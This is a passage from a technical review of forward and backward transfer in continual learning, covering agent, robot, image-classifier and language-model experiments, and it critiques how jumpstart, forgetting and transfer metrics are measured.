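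One possible reason is that the agents had less practice with each recipe. Every pool gets the same number of steps, so each recipe gets 6.25 million at diversity 16 and about 390,000 at diversity 256. This might explain the lower success on the current pool, but it doesn't explain why, at diversity 256, success on the first pool rose from 0.77 to 0.93 over the rest of the sequence without any further practice on it. The agents ended up better at tasks they had last practiced 900 million steps earlier than at those they had just practiced. An unusually easy first pool could contribute to this difference, and rotating the order of the pools would test that.

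Seth and colleagues think that later training improves the agent's knowledge of all the pools at the expense of knowledge specific to the current one. They suggest a form of "primacy bias", in which the features an agent learns first shape what it learns later. The agents could still improve on the first pool, which the linear models require for backward gains. But unfinished learning isn't enough to explain the result, because agents at diversity 16 had even more room to improve after their first pool, and backward transfer improved with diversity.

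Several changes to the agent failed to restore steady improvement at diversity 256. One was replay, in which the agent trained again on an earlier pool after each new one, for a fifth of the usual number of steps. Another was continual backpropagation, a remedy for loss of plasticity that keeps replacing a few of the hidden units that contribute least. Replacing the agent's recurrent memory network with a transformer didn't help either, nor did any of 16 combinations of layer widths. With replay, continual backpropagation or a transformer, diversity still improved backward transfer. Seth and colleagues tested these changes mostly one at a time, so a combination might work better.

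When each pool had its own output head, success fell to about 0.1 at each switch, as expected when a trained network gets a random head, and then recovered to the level of the other methods. The backward gains disappeared. Seth and colleagues conclude that a shared head is key to learning what the pools have in common. Another possible cause of the lost gains is that the first pool's head stops changing after that pool, while the layers below it continue to train for nine more. The old head may no longer fit the features it receives, even if those features have improved. The image classifiers of Ramasesh and colleagues had a similar problem, since their internal activity supported much better answers than their outputs gave. Refitting the first pool's head at the end of the sequence would show whether this also happened in Banyan.

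Results were similar in Kinetix, a simulated two-dimensional world with motors, joints and thrusters, where the tasks are much less orderly. The agent always has to make a green object touch a blue one without touching a red one, in randomly generated scenes. Success rates were lower than in Banyan, but they kept improving across ten pools at intermediate diversity and levelled off with 65,536 scenes per pool. Backward transfer to the first pool was strongly negative with one or 256 scenes per pool, and positive with 65,536. The main ten-pool experiments in Banyan and Kinetix used only three random seeds per setting, but the same pattern appeared in two very different worlds, so it is less likely to be an artifact of Banyan's design.

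### A jumpstart or ordinary generalization

The transfer gap compares an agent with its own earlier performance and not with a fresh learner. Three invented agents show how this can mislead, assuming that a fresh learner would start the second pool at 0.10:

| Agent | End of first pool | Start of second pool | Transfer gap | Jumpstart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
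| Learned well, lost nothing at the switch | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Learned better, lost a little at the switch | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.10 | 0.75 |

The agent with the best start has the largest transfer gap. A gap near zero is evidence of useful transfer only if success was already high, because an agent that learned nothing also has a gap of zero.

In Banyan, the agents with separate heads give a rough estimate of the missing baseline, because they scored about 0.1 whenever they had to use a new, random head. Against that baseline, an agent that starts a pool at 0.8 has a jumpstart of about 70 points. Seth and colleagues also found that starting success itself rose with diversity, so the gap did not shrink merely because the agents had learned less from the first pool.

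It is less clear whether the second pool counts as a new task. When only the layouts change, both pools come from the same generator and use the same recipes, so starting success on 10,000 new layouts is an ordinary test score on held-out examples. The transfer gap is then the generalization gap between training and test performance, which usually shrinks with more training examples. New topologies are a harder test because the agent has to carry out steps in an order it has not practiced. In the ten-pool experiment, Seth and colleagues also prevented specific merges and transformations from recurring in later pools. Because the agents couldn't rely on remembering which objects combine, their high starting success is better evidence of transfer than the results for new layouts.

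Diversity may also help simply because a larger first pool is more likely to include tasks that closely resemble those in the second. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compared two ways of choosing training tasks. One made every task equally likely, while the other gave equal weight to each branch of a similarity tree, so that groups of near-duplicates appeared less often. Performance depended more on how closely the chosen tasks resembled the test tasks than on their diversity alone. The models did not train on one block of tasks after another, but the finding suggests that a useful control for Banyan would be to increase the number of recipes in the first pool while keeping their similarity to the second pool constant.

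The boundaries between pools are also partly a matter of definition. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that if training does not depend on where one task ends and the next begins, moving the boundaries should leave accuracy unchanged but can alter transfer and forgetting scores. Training for the standard PPO agents in Banyan does not depend on task boundaries, so one could describe their ten pools of 256 recipes as a single task with 2,560 recipes, presented in ten blocks. The same starting scores would then measure generalization within a task.

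In their own experiment, the same team moved a teacher network's weights along a fixed path and trained a student on 5, 10 or 50 points along it, keeping total computation the same. When the path was divided more finely, the student made larger errors on the parts least like the end and smaller errors on the parts most like it. The choice of boundaries can therefore affect what a network retains when that choice also changes the training data.

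This limits what we can learn from Banyan about transfer between more distant tasks, though a high starting score is just as useful to someone who needs an agent to handle new recipes. A stronger test would change something that all the pools share, such as how objects combine, and compare experienced agents with fresh ones throughout training.

### Tasks built from shared stages

*Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) compares networks that have already learned some tasks with networks that have not. It uses six tasks from neuroscience, each built from stages, so what the tasks have in common is known exactly. In one, the network receives a direction, retains it after the signal disappears, and then responds in that direction. Another has the same first stages but requires a response in the opposite direction. One part of the system infers the current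 stage, and a recurrent network uses a separate set of weights for each stage, so tasks that share a stage also share its weights.

Forward transfer, which here means faster learning rather than better starting performance, was positive for nearly all pairs of tasks. The exceptions were the two memory tasks, which benefited reliably only from each other. Earlier training on tasks with less overlap could speed up their initial learning, but their loss sometimes settled slightly higher than when they were learned from scratch.

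A further test measured how quickly the system could combine familiar stages in a new order. After training on three tasks that together contained every stage of a fourth, it reached about 83% accuracy on the fourth within 40 trials. The recurrent network's weights stayed frozen, and only the part that infers the stages kept learning. Three other systems with the same earlier training reached 53% to 64% after 512 trials. The successful system still needed examples to learn the order of the stages, so this is evidence of very fast learning, not of high accuracy before training on the fourth task.

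Backward transfer appeared when the system switched tasks after 2,560 trials instead of the usual 256,000. The loss on the first task kept falling during training on the second, as long as the two tasks shared stages. This fits the linear models, in which backward transfer requires that learning on the old task be unfinished.

The same experiment produced no backward gains with orthogonal weight-space projection, even when each task lasted 3,840 trials. This more constrained method suppresses weight changes in directions that earlier tasks used, which protects those tasks from harmful changes but also blocks changes that could improve them. In the full six-task sequence, it also made later tasks progressively harder to learn. However, the method ran on an ordinary recurrent network without separate weights for each stage, so the constraint may not be the only reason for the difference. Training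 that network just as briefly without the constraint would show how much of the difference is due to the network's design.

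## Image, game and robot benchmarks

Experimenters can choose how much constructed tasks have in common, whereas a benchmark fixes the tasks, their order and their labels so that anyone can run a new training method on the same sequence and compare scores. These choices limit how much forward transfer any method can show. Wołczyk and colleagues consider sequences of Atari video games, a familiar test for reinforcement learning, of limited use for studying transfer because the games overlap so little. For *Continual World*, they measured how much each robot task helped with the others, then chose and ordered ten tasks so that the amount of help would vary along the sequence.

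### Rotated digits, permuted digits and new classes

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) measured forward and backward transfer on three sequences of 20 tasks, showing the networks each training example once. Two of the sequences use handwritten digits, with the same labels, 0 to 9, and one output head for all tasks. One scrambles the pixels differently for each task, and the other rotates the digits by a different angle, between 0 and 180 degrees. The third sequence uses CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each of its tasks has five new classes and its own output head.

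Their training method, Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), stores some examples from each old task. If an update would raise the loss on the stored examples of any old task, GEM replaces it with the nearest update that would not. The table compares GEM with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and with ordinary training. Each cell gives forward transfer, then backward transfer, in percentage points:

| Method | Permuted digits | Rotated digits | CIFAR-100 |
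|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +0.9 / −19.8 | +42.5 / −9.0 | −0.1 / −12.3 |
| EWC | +0.5 / −16.5 | +55.2 / −20.5 | −0.8 / −8.0 |
| GEM | +0.9 / +2.5 | +66.5 / +0.5 | −0.8 / +0.4 |

Forward transfer here means the jumpstart, and only the rotated digits produced a substantial jumpstart. On CIFAR-100, starting accuracy stays near the 20% chance level because the heads are untrained. On the permuted digits, each new pixel permutation scrambles the shapes the network has learned.

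A small rotation leaves those shapes largely intact, and neighboring tasks are about 9 degrees apart if the 20 angles are evenly spread. After training on the first rotation, the GEM network scored 72% on it, 64% on the second, 53% on the third and 37% on the fifth. Accuracy fell to 10%, about chance, on the twelfth. It was slightly higher on the last rotation, at 17%, perhaps because 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down.

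Much of the 66.5 points therefore comes from the order of the tasks. Each new rotation is close to the one before it, and the GEM network started every task after the first at between 64% and 85% accuracy. If the second task had rotated the digits by about 100 degrees, the same network would have started it near chance.

A shared head was not enough for a jumpstart, even on the rotations. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also trained a network with a separate input layer for each task and shared layers above it. It finished with an average accuracy of 76%, compared with 53% for ordinary training, but its forward transfer was only 1.8 points. Each new task's input layer was untrained, so the shared layers could not use its output.

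The differences between methods are harder to interpret, because Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tuned the learning rate separately for each one. On the rotations, they used 0.003 for ordinary training, 0.01 for EWC and 0.1 for GEM. After the first task, the three networks scored 28%, 54% and 72% on it. A network that misclassifies most upright digits has learned little that could help with tilted ones, and it also has little to forget. Part of GEM's advantage in forward transfer probably comes from learning each task better initially.

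GEM's backward gains may not come entirely from the new tasks either. Its corrected updates include gradients from the stored examples, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato added a setting that gives those gradients extra weight, so the network gets some further practice on old tasks. This could explain why its accuracy on the first permutation rose from 73% to 80% over the sequence, even though the later permutations had almost nothing visible in common with the first. With five passes through each rotation task instead of one, GEM's backward transfer became slightly negative, at −2 points, and ordinary training's fell to −40. As in the linear models, more thorough training on each task left less room for later improvement.

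### What a short sequence can miss

Most benchmarks present each task only once. Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022) show in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* that this can hide what a network has retained. They trained a classifier on five CIFAR-100 classes, then on distractor tasks with other classes and scrambled pixels. In direct tests, the network appeared to forget the first task completely, even when every fifth task was a repeat of it.

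They also measured the network's accuracy on the first task after one epoch of retraining. This accuracy declined only slowly as the distractors accumulated. When the first task came back regularly, accuracy after retraining tended to rise, and it rose faster when the task returned more often. The network had kept something useful for relearning the task that did not show in its performance before retraining.

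Direct test accuracy also improved with enough repetition. In another experiment, each task contained a random subset of the digit classes, and Lesort and colleagues tested a single-head network on all ten. Over the first few tasks, the network seemed to recognize only the current classes. Over a much longer sequence, most of the training methods reached the accuracy of ordinary training on shuffled data. A benchmark limited to the first few tasks would have shown the forgetting but not the later improvement.

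### Does preventing forgetting reduce forward transfer?

The main *Continual World* sequence consists of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as hammering and closing a window, repeated once in the same order. The agent gets a million steps on each task. Wołczyk and colleagues measured forward transfer over the whole training curve, with these results:

| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
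|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without protection | 0.05 | 0.73 | +0.20 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| Replay of all past experience | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

EWC almost eliminated forgetting, but its agents performed worse while training on new tasks than agents trained from scratch. The gap was much larger with the cruder penalty, which treats every weight as equally important. Wołczyk and colleagues conclude that many methods sacrifice forward transfer to reduce forgetting.

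PackNet avoids this sacrifice. After each task, it removes the less important weights, freezes the rest, and leaves the freed capacity for later tasks. It had no forgetting and about the same forward transfer as fine-tuning without protection against forgetting. However, it requires the task's identity at test time and the number of tasks in advance.

Wołczyk and colleagues estimated that an agent should reach a forward transfer score of 0.46 if it could draw on the single most helpful earlier task each time, but even the best scores were well below that. Their tests on shorter sequences suggest that forgetting is one reason for the gap, since an agent can't transfer knowledge it has lost. They chose a task A that helped with task C and put a less helpful task B between them. Agents then benefited less on C than when they went straight from A to C, even with methods that protect against forgetting.

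Repeating the ten tasks lowered forward transfer, even though the agents had already practiced every task. It fell from 0.32 on the first pass to 0.08 on the second for fine-tuning, and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet. Each repeated task had a new output head, so the agents could not immediately return to their old performance. They also discarded their stored experience at every switch and usually began collecting new experience with random actions. When an agent trained on the same task twice in a row, transfer improved if it kept its stored experience or explored with its current policy, so the training procedure had kept agents from using some of what they knew.

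Chen and colleagues' 2023 study of image classifiers argues that such results depend on how one measures forward transfer. They used a few-shot probe of the frozen features to compare methods ranging from plain fine-tuning to training on all the old data. Methods that forgot less generally had better probe scores. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, the rank correlation between retention and probe accuracy was 0.88 to 0.92 for networks with random starting weights. It was only 0.3 to 0.4 with the same images split into five tasks of 20 classes each.

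In an experiment that split ImageNet into 100 tasks, the same networks supported opposite conclusions about whether less forgetting helps new learning, depending on the measure. Replay reduced forgetting from 54.6 to 27.6 points, but accuracy immediately after training on each task also fell, from 72.2% to 69.7%. By that measure, retaining old tasks made new learning worse. Yet across the methods on this sequence, less forgetting correlated with better probe scores, at 0.79 to 0.85.

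The probe results do not prove that retention itself improved the features. Some of the methods that forgot least trained on all the earlier data, so their features may have been better because they had more examples. A smaller comparison using EWC avoids this problem because EWC uses no old data. On five two-class tasks, EWC reduced forgetting from 32 to 22 points and raised probe accuracy with ten examples per class from 71.6% to 74.3%. The confidence intervals, about two points on each side, overlap, so this evidence is only suggestive.

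EWC could plausibly improve the features while slowing later training. The training curve is therefore more relevant to someone who will keep the penalty on while the network learns, and the probe to someone building features for other people to adapt freely.

Chen and colleagues also found improvements on old tasks without any protection against forgetting. On a 100-class version of CLEAR, whose photographs change gradually over a decade, plain fine-tuning from random weights raised accuracy on earlier periods by an average of 5.1 points. With an ImageNet-pretrained network, the average change was about zero. That network had much less room to improve, since it averaged 86% just after training on each period, compared with 47% for the randomly initialized one. The randomly initialized network had made 100 passes through each period's images, but it could still learn more about the same classes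 from later photographs.

### Networks that start well and end badly

A jumpstart does not guarantee a good result at the end of training. In Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams's warm-starting experiments, both halves of the dataset have the same classes, so the network begins the second stage far above chance. It fits the training images as well as a network trained from scratch, but its final test accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about four points lower. Ash and Adams propose shrinking all the weights towards zero and adding a little random noise before training continues. This greatly narrows the accuracy gap while keeping much of the time saved by starting from the old weights.

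Over a long series of tasks, accuracy on new tasks can improve before it declines. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks, each of which required telling apart two classes of ImageNet photographs. They reset the output weights for every new pair, so there was no jumpstart to measure. With suitable settings, accuracy after training rose from task to task at first. It reached 89% on an early task but fell to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a linear classifier.

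The pairs came in random order, so there is no reason to think later tasks were harder. The network had become worse at learning. A benchmark with only a few tasks might have shown the rise but not the decline. Continual backpropagation largely prevented the decline here, although it did not restore steady improvement in Banyan.

In reinforcement learning, earlier training can do harm much sooner. In *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Hongjoon Ahn and colleagues (2025) studied Meta-World, the collection of robot-arm tasks from which the *Continual World* sequence is drawn. They found that an agent with earlier training often learned a new task worse than a fresh agent, and that several existing remedies for loss of plasticity did not solve the problem. Wołczyk and colleagues had found only a few mild cases of negative transfer between pairs of their ten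 tasks. The choice of tasks and training settings may explain the difference.

Ahn and colleagues use one network to learn new tasks and another to remember old ones, so that old weights can't interfere with new learning. The first network is reset to random weights before each task. After it learns the task, the second network learns to reproduce the first one's behavior on the new task and the behavior of earlier experts on the old ones.

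The learner that starts from random weights also gets no benefit from earlier tasks, so its forward transfer should be about zero. That would still beat the five of seven protective methods in *Continual World* that had negative scores. But if an agent could gain 0.46 in forward transfer from its most helpful earlier tasks, resetting the weights gives up a large benefit.

*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) presents CompoNet, a system designed to keep forward transfer without letting new training alter old skills. CompoNet freezes the policy for each finished task and adds a trainable module for the next. The module receives the current state and the outputs of all earlier policies. It computes a weighted mixture of those outputs, then uses its own small network to adjust or override the result.

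In CompoNet, the module for a new task only has to learn to select an old policy if one already solves the task. If a combination of old policies would work, the module can learn the combination, and if none of them helps, it can learn a new policy. Malagón and colleagues tested CompoNet on Atari and Meta-World tasks. They report that it needs only a few training steps when the old policies contain a solution, and that unhelpful policies do not interfere with learning. Because the mixture weights need training, the design offers fast learning but does not guarantee a jumpstart. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of tasks, whereas in some earlier systems it grew with the square of the number of tasks.

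### Robot policies built on pretrained models

The robot agents described so far began with random weights and could not read instructions. Vision-language-action models follow instructions written in ordinary language, so they can attempt an unfamiliar task as soon as someone describes it. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles everyday objects.

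*Simple Recipe Works* (March 2026) trains a pretrained model on three LIBERO suites, one task at a time, with no data from earlier tasks. It uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. The figures are averages over three random seeds:

| Suite | Success on training tasks, before and after | Forgetting | Success on unseen tasks, before and after |
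|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 56.9% → 81.2% | 0.3 points | 51.5% → 57.1% |
| Object | 55.6% → 93.2% | 1.0 points | 19.6% → 25.4% |
| Long-horizon | 83.0% → 89.8% | −2.4 points | 83.4% → 86.6% |

The unseen tasks never appear in the training sequence, so the last column shows a true jumpstart. But most of the starting success comes from pretraining, and the sequence adds only three to six points. The suites rank differently when each gain is measured as a share of the gap to perfect success. The long-horizon suite has the smallest gain in points, but that gain closes about a fifth of the gap, while the object suite's gain closes only 7%.

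Plain sequential fine-tuning reached final success rates only 0.7 to 4.6 points lower than training on all the tasks together, and it did better on unseen tasks in two of the three suites. EWC had higher forward transfer than plain fine-tuning on the object suite (10.0 points against 7.1) and the long-horizon suite (3.0 against 0.5), but lower final success on all three suites. EWC did not prevent a good start on later tasks, but it seems to have limited what the model learned once training on them began, which is consistent with the difference between the probe and the training curve.

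A second study from the same month seems to contradict the finding that sequential fine-tuning is enough. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) uses two models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, on LIBERO suites of ten tasks. The models learn by imitating demonstrations instead of from rewards. Their average forgetting, in percentage points, was:

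| Model | Training | Object suite | LIBERO-10 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | Sequential | 69.6 | 56.2 |
| Pi0 | EWC | 60.8 | 54.3 |
| Pi0 | Replay | −0.7 | −7.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Sequential | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | EWC | 76.6 | 72.8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Replay | 0.4 | 8.2 |

Pretraining mainly reduced the amount of old data these models needed to replay. Despite the title, they still forgot severely without replay. With 2% of each earlier task's data stored, the pretrained models lost about 10 to 20 points, while smaller policies without pretraining lost 40 to 50. With only 0.2% stored, all of them forgot the earlier tasks almost completely.

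The different training methods probably explain much of the disagreement. A model that learns from its own attempts reinforces behavior it can already produce, whereas imitation can pull it towards movements it would rarely make. In the reinforcement learning study, removing any one of the large pretrained model, LoRA, or training on the model's own attempts markedly increased forgetting. Sequential fine-tuning was sufficient with all three, but the imitation-trained models needed replay. The two studies also differ in other ways, including how they divide the tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of imitation.

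The imitation study also compares three versions of Pi0 with the same architecture, each replaying about 20% of the old data. Average success across three suites was 65.5% for the version trained from random weights, 89.9% for the one with vision-language pretraining, and 86.3% for the one further pretrained on robot data. None of them forgot much. The version without pretraining had slightly positive backward transfer but learned the tasks much less well. The further pretraining on robot data did not improve success with this much replay, although it reduced forgetting when very little old data was stored. As in the image experiments by Lesort and colleagues, a little retraining quickly restored many skills that the models seemed to have lost.

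A robot policy's structure can also affect its forward transfer score. *VLA-OS* (2025) trained several kinds of policy on ten long LIBERO tasks in turn, without protection against forgetting. Policies that planned the task before acting had higher forward transfer than those that produced actions directly, but they forgot faster. Visual plans led to higher forward transfer and slower forgetting than plans in words. However, LIBERO's forward transfer score averages success during training on each new task, without subtracting the score of a fresh learner. Planning may therefore have raised the score by making every task easier to learn, including the first, without increasing what the policies carried over. *CRL-VLA* (2026) instead measures success before training on the new task and subtracts a baseline, so its forward transfer scores are not comparable with those from *VLA-OS*, even on the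 same robot tasks.

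## Language models trained on one domain after another

Developers usually add a new domain to a large language model by continuing to train it on text from that domain or by fine-tuning it on examples of particular tasks. Both methods change weights that the model also uses for other domains and tasks, so either can help or harm its performance on those.

### Perplexity and continued pretraining

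In continued pretraining, a model keeps predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), but on text from a new domain. Many next words are usually reasonable, so researchers report perplexity instead of accuracy. If the model gives probability $P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$ to the token that actually comes next, its perplexity over $T$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right).$$

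The quantity in brackets is the standard training loss for language models, which Chen and colleagues set out in their 2026 survey. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, and lower values are better.

A jumpstart can look very large when the baseline is a model with random weights. *The Word and the Way* (2026) describes three versions of a German medical model. The two that began with random weights had starting perplexities of about 57,000 on medical documents, while the third, which began with the weights of a general German model, started at 12.64. Most of that advantage probably comes from having already learned German, so the comparison is weak evidence about which earlier domains help with medicine. Studies of domain sequences usually compare against a model already trained on the language.

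Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, continued training four sizes of GPT-2 on 159 domains, one after another, taken from Wikipedia and academic papers. Each domain was a subfield, such as topology, within a broader field, such as mathematics. They trained the models in two orders, one with similar fields next to each other and one shuffled at random. The baseline was the original GPT-2's perplexity on the same text.

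When similar domains followed one another, positive forward transfer was rare. After a few domains, the models could be much worse at predicting a future field than the original GPT-2. They did best on astrophysics just after training on physics. In the one random order tested, the smallest model had lower perplexity than the original on future academic domains, and its advantage grew as training went on, but it remained worse on future Wikipedia domains. Yıldız and colleagues point out that the academic portion was about five times as large as the Wikipedia portion, so the model may have adapted to academic writing.

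The comparison between the two orders is also uneven. In the similar order, Yıldız and colleagues tested forward transfer only after the model finished a whole field, so they did not measure starting perplexity on neighboring subfields, where a jumpstart seems most likely. Average perplexities after training suggest that these small steps did help:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on each domain alone | Similar order: after each domain → at the end | Random order: after each domain → at the end |
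|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 27.90 | 20.36 | 19.46 → 27.52 | 21.04 → 22.47 |
| GPT-2 medium | 21.54 | 18.58 | 16.58 → 20.11 | 16.84 → 19.01 |
| GPT-2 large | 18.89 | 14.43 | 14.33 → 18.68 | 15.13 → 17.19 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.36 | 12.43 | 12.28 → 15.29 | 13.89 → 15.24 |

In the similar order, all four models did better just after training on a domain than copies of the original trained on that domain alone, though the margin was tiny for the two largest. In the random order, only the medium model did better.

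Yıldız and colleagues report positive backward transfer in the random order, but they compare later perplexity with that of the original GPT-2, which had not yet been trained on the domain. When later perplexity is compared with perplexity just after training on the domain, both orders caused forgetting on average. The random order caused less, perhaps because it kept returning to every broad field and so worked partly like replay.

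### From Python to JavaScript

*TFGN* (Ganguli, May 2026) used fewer, more distinct domains. The sequence was prose, Python, mathematics, biomedical text, Chinese and JavaScript, with a billion tokens of each. TFGN is an addition to a language model that is meant to prevent training on one domain from disturbing the others. Ganguli has not published how it works.

Ganguli measures forward transfer as the percentage fall in a domain's perplexity from the end of the prose phase to the last test before training on that domain. The baseline is the same model after the prose phase rather than a fresh model. Training of the Llama model stopped after mathematics, so the table gives its final perplexity on the three domains it was never trained on.

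| Domain | GPT-2 Medium, from random weights | Llama 3.1 8B, already pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 37.1 → 14.1 | 23.05 → 16.87 |
| Mathematics | 49.6 → 41.2 | 18.26 → 17.82 |
| Biomedical text | 31.6 → 31.5 | 9.96 → 9.98 |
| Chinese | 52.0 → 51.5 | 90.22 → 90.99 |

JavaScript perplexity fell by 62% in the GPT-2 model and 27% in Llama. Training on Python accounts for nearly all of this drop, since the GPT-2 model's JavaScript perplexity had already reached 13.9 by the end of the Python phase. The two languages share much of their syntax. Perplexity on mathematics fell by 17% in GPT-2 but only 2% in Llama, and the other two domains barely changed.

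Ganguli presents these gains as evidence that TFGN preserves useful transfer. However, ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 Medium produced a larger jumpstart, with JavaScript perplexity falling from 34.89 to 4.87 after training on Python. It also almost doubled prose perplexity during the Python phase, from 33.79 to 65.72, while in the TFGN model prose perplexity rose only from 31.2 to 31.4. The ordinary model had learned Python much more thoroughly (a perplexity of 2.80, against 10.8), which may explain both its larger jumpstart on JavaScript and its greater loss on prose.

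The protection may also have blocked backward transfer. In the ordinary model, Python perplexity had risen to 8.27 by the end of the Chinese phase, and training on JavaScript brought it back down to 4.30. In the TFGN model, Python perplexity stayed at 11.8 throughout the JavaScript phase.

### Headroom and a persistent carrier

Training on related domains may still not help if the model can learn the new task well without it. Meng and colleagues argued in July 2026 that transfer during learning requires three things: headroom on the new task, a carrier that keeps supplying the earlier knowledge throughout training, and a suitable source. They studied tasks with few labelled examples, where earlier experience should help most. Most of their experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language models with LoRA on eight tasks from TRACE, a benchmark that includes arithmetic, science questions, summarization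 and code.

They estimate headroom by giving the model more examples of the new task. If $S_t(N)$ is test accuracy after training on $N$ examples of task $t$, then

$$\text{headroom}_t(N)=S_t(N_{\max})-S_t(N),$$

where $N_{\max}$ is 500, ten times their usual 50 examples. On an arithmetic task called NumGLUE-cm, accuracy was 0.397 with 10 examples and 0.588 with 500, so headroom at 10 examples was 0.191.

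With 10 arithmetic examples, adding selected data from earlier tasks to the training set raised accuracy by 0.066, or 35% of the headroom. This was about as good as training on 20 arithmetic examples alone, so the old data replaced about ten new labels. The gain shrank as the number of arithmetic examples grew but stayed positive. On some other tasks, it became negative once little headroom remained.

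Larger models also had less to gain. Across the TRACE tasks, the benefit of even the best source fell to zero at 7 billion parameters. On a separate suite of 15 tasks, ten times as much data raised a small model's accuracy by only 0.02 on average. The best of 14 ways to reuse old weights added 0.005, which was within the variation between random seeds.

Meng and colleagues treat headroom as a limit on transfer, but accuracy with 500 examples is not a true maximum, because another task could teach something useful that those examples lack. Headroom is better understood as a check on whether a benchmark leaves enough room to detect transfer.

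Meng and colleagues compared three ways of using the same source task. Starting with the LoRA weights from that task gave an early advantage, but it disappeared with further training. A penalty that kept pulling the weights towards the source weights achieved about two-thirds of the gain from mixing in source examples throughout training. They conclude that the source data or weights must keep influencing the model throughout training for the earlier knowledge to carry over.

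The differences behind this conclusion are small. Average accuracy on five pairs of tasks was 44.7% without help, 45.3% with the penalty and 45.5% with source examples. A stronger penalty reduced it to 44.1%. The two-thirds figure therefore refers to a gain of about half a percentage point.

The initial advantage disappeared, as one would expect after so much training. The small model trained for 500 steps on four examples at a time, enough to go through a set of 50 examples 40 times. A better start also fades in the linear models as learners converge. It is still useful if the model has to perform immediately or can train only briefly.

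### Choosing a suitable source

Meng and colleagues tested all 56 ordered pairs of TRACE tasks. For each pair, they trained a model on 50 examples of the target task mixed in equal parts with source data, then compared its test loss with that of a model trained only on the target. A negative change in loss means the source helped. NumGLUE-ds is a second arithmetic task, and 20Minuten uses German news text.

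| Source | Target | Change in target loss |
|---|---|---|
| NumGLUE-cm | NumGLUE-ds | −0.88 |
| NumGLUE-ds | NumGLUE-cm | −0.20 |
| NumGLUE-cm | Science questions | −0.03 |
| Science questions | NumGLUE-cm | +0.26 |
| Science questions | 20Minuten | −0.75 |
| 20Minuten | Science questions | +0.27 |

Training on either arithmetic task helped with the other, but much more in one direction. Training on science questions first greatly reduced the loss on 20Minuten, while training on 20Minuten first hurt performance on science questions. A single similarity score for each pair could not predict the results in both directions.

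Tasks that required longer written answers benefited from nearly every source. Science questions were even the best source for Python code, with a change of −0.76. These benefits may come from reduced overfitting more than from shared knowledge, because mixing in other data halves the number of times the model sees each of the 50 target examples. Training with unrelated text in place of the source would test this explanation. Meng and colleagues found that related and unrelated sources helped almost equally on six pairs of tasks from another collection.

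Testing every pair would be impractical for a model that keeps receiving new tasks, so they look for a way to predict the best source before training. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, $BA$, to the existing weights. $B$ starts at zero, so only $B$ receives a gradient at first. Meng and colleagues average this gradient over ten batches from each task, always at the same starting weights, and compare the directions:

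$$\text{score}(j,t)=\frac{\langle g_j,g_t\rangle}{\lVert g_j\rVert\,\lVert g_t\rVert}.$$

The source that the gradient method scored highest was the best one for four of the eight targets, all of them among the five classification tasks. Methods based on input similarity found the best source for at most two targets. With seven possible sources per target, random choice would find about one, and would find four or more only about 2% of the time. The gradient method therefore seems to work better than chance, but it found the best source for only two more targets than the best input-similarity method.

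A more direct experiment supports using gradient direction. After one update on the target task, Meng and colleagues added a second update of the same size from another task and measured the loss on new target examples. Tasks with well-aligned gradients reduced the loss by 0.30, moderately aligned ones by 0.12, and poorly aligned ones by 0.02. A second update on another batch of target examples reduced it by 1.08, so even well-aligned tasks helped much less than more target data.

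### Selective and uniform replay

Transfer-Selective Replay (TSR) uses these scores to choose which old examples to replay. It keeps 100 examples from every finished task, along with the task's average gradient and a snapshot of the LoRA weights. When a new task arrives, TSR compares the new task's gradient with the stored ones and is more likely to select old tasks whose gradients align better. About half the training batches come from old tasks. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions close to those of an old snapshot, mainly to limit forgetting.

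The comparison method, uniform replay, draws equally on all past tasks. The scores below are average accuracies over five seeds, on TRACE and on a sequence of eight NumGLUE arithmetic tasks. The first score column shows accuracy just after training on each task, and the second shows accuracy at the end of the sequence. Each cell lists uniform replay first.

| Sequence and model size | Just after each task | End of sequence |
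|---|---|---|
| TRACE, 0.5 billion parameters | 42.7% / 43.9% | 45.1% / 47.5% |
| TRACE, 7 billion | 66.2% / 67.0% | 65.6% / 68.4% |
| NumGLUE, 0.5 billion | 31.4% / 33.0% | 33.6% / 35.3% |
| NumGLUE, 7 billion | 57.9% / 58.2% | 57.8% / 58.8% |

TSR did better in every comparison, and its backward transfer was positive in all four settings. Forward transfer should appear in the accuracy just after training on each task, but TSR raised that accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.6 points, and differences between seeds were often about as large. On TRACE, at least half of the final advantage came from better retention.

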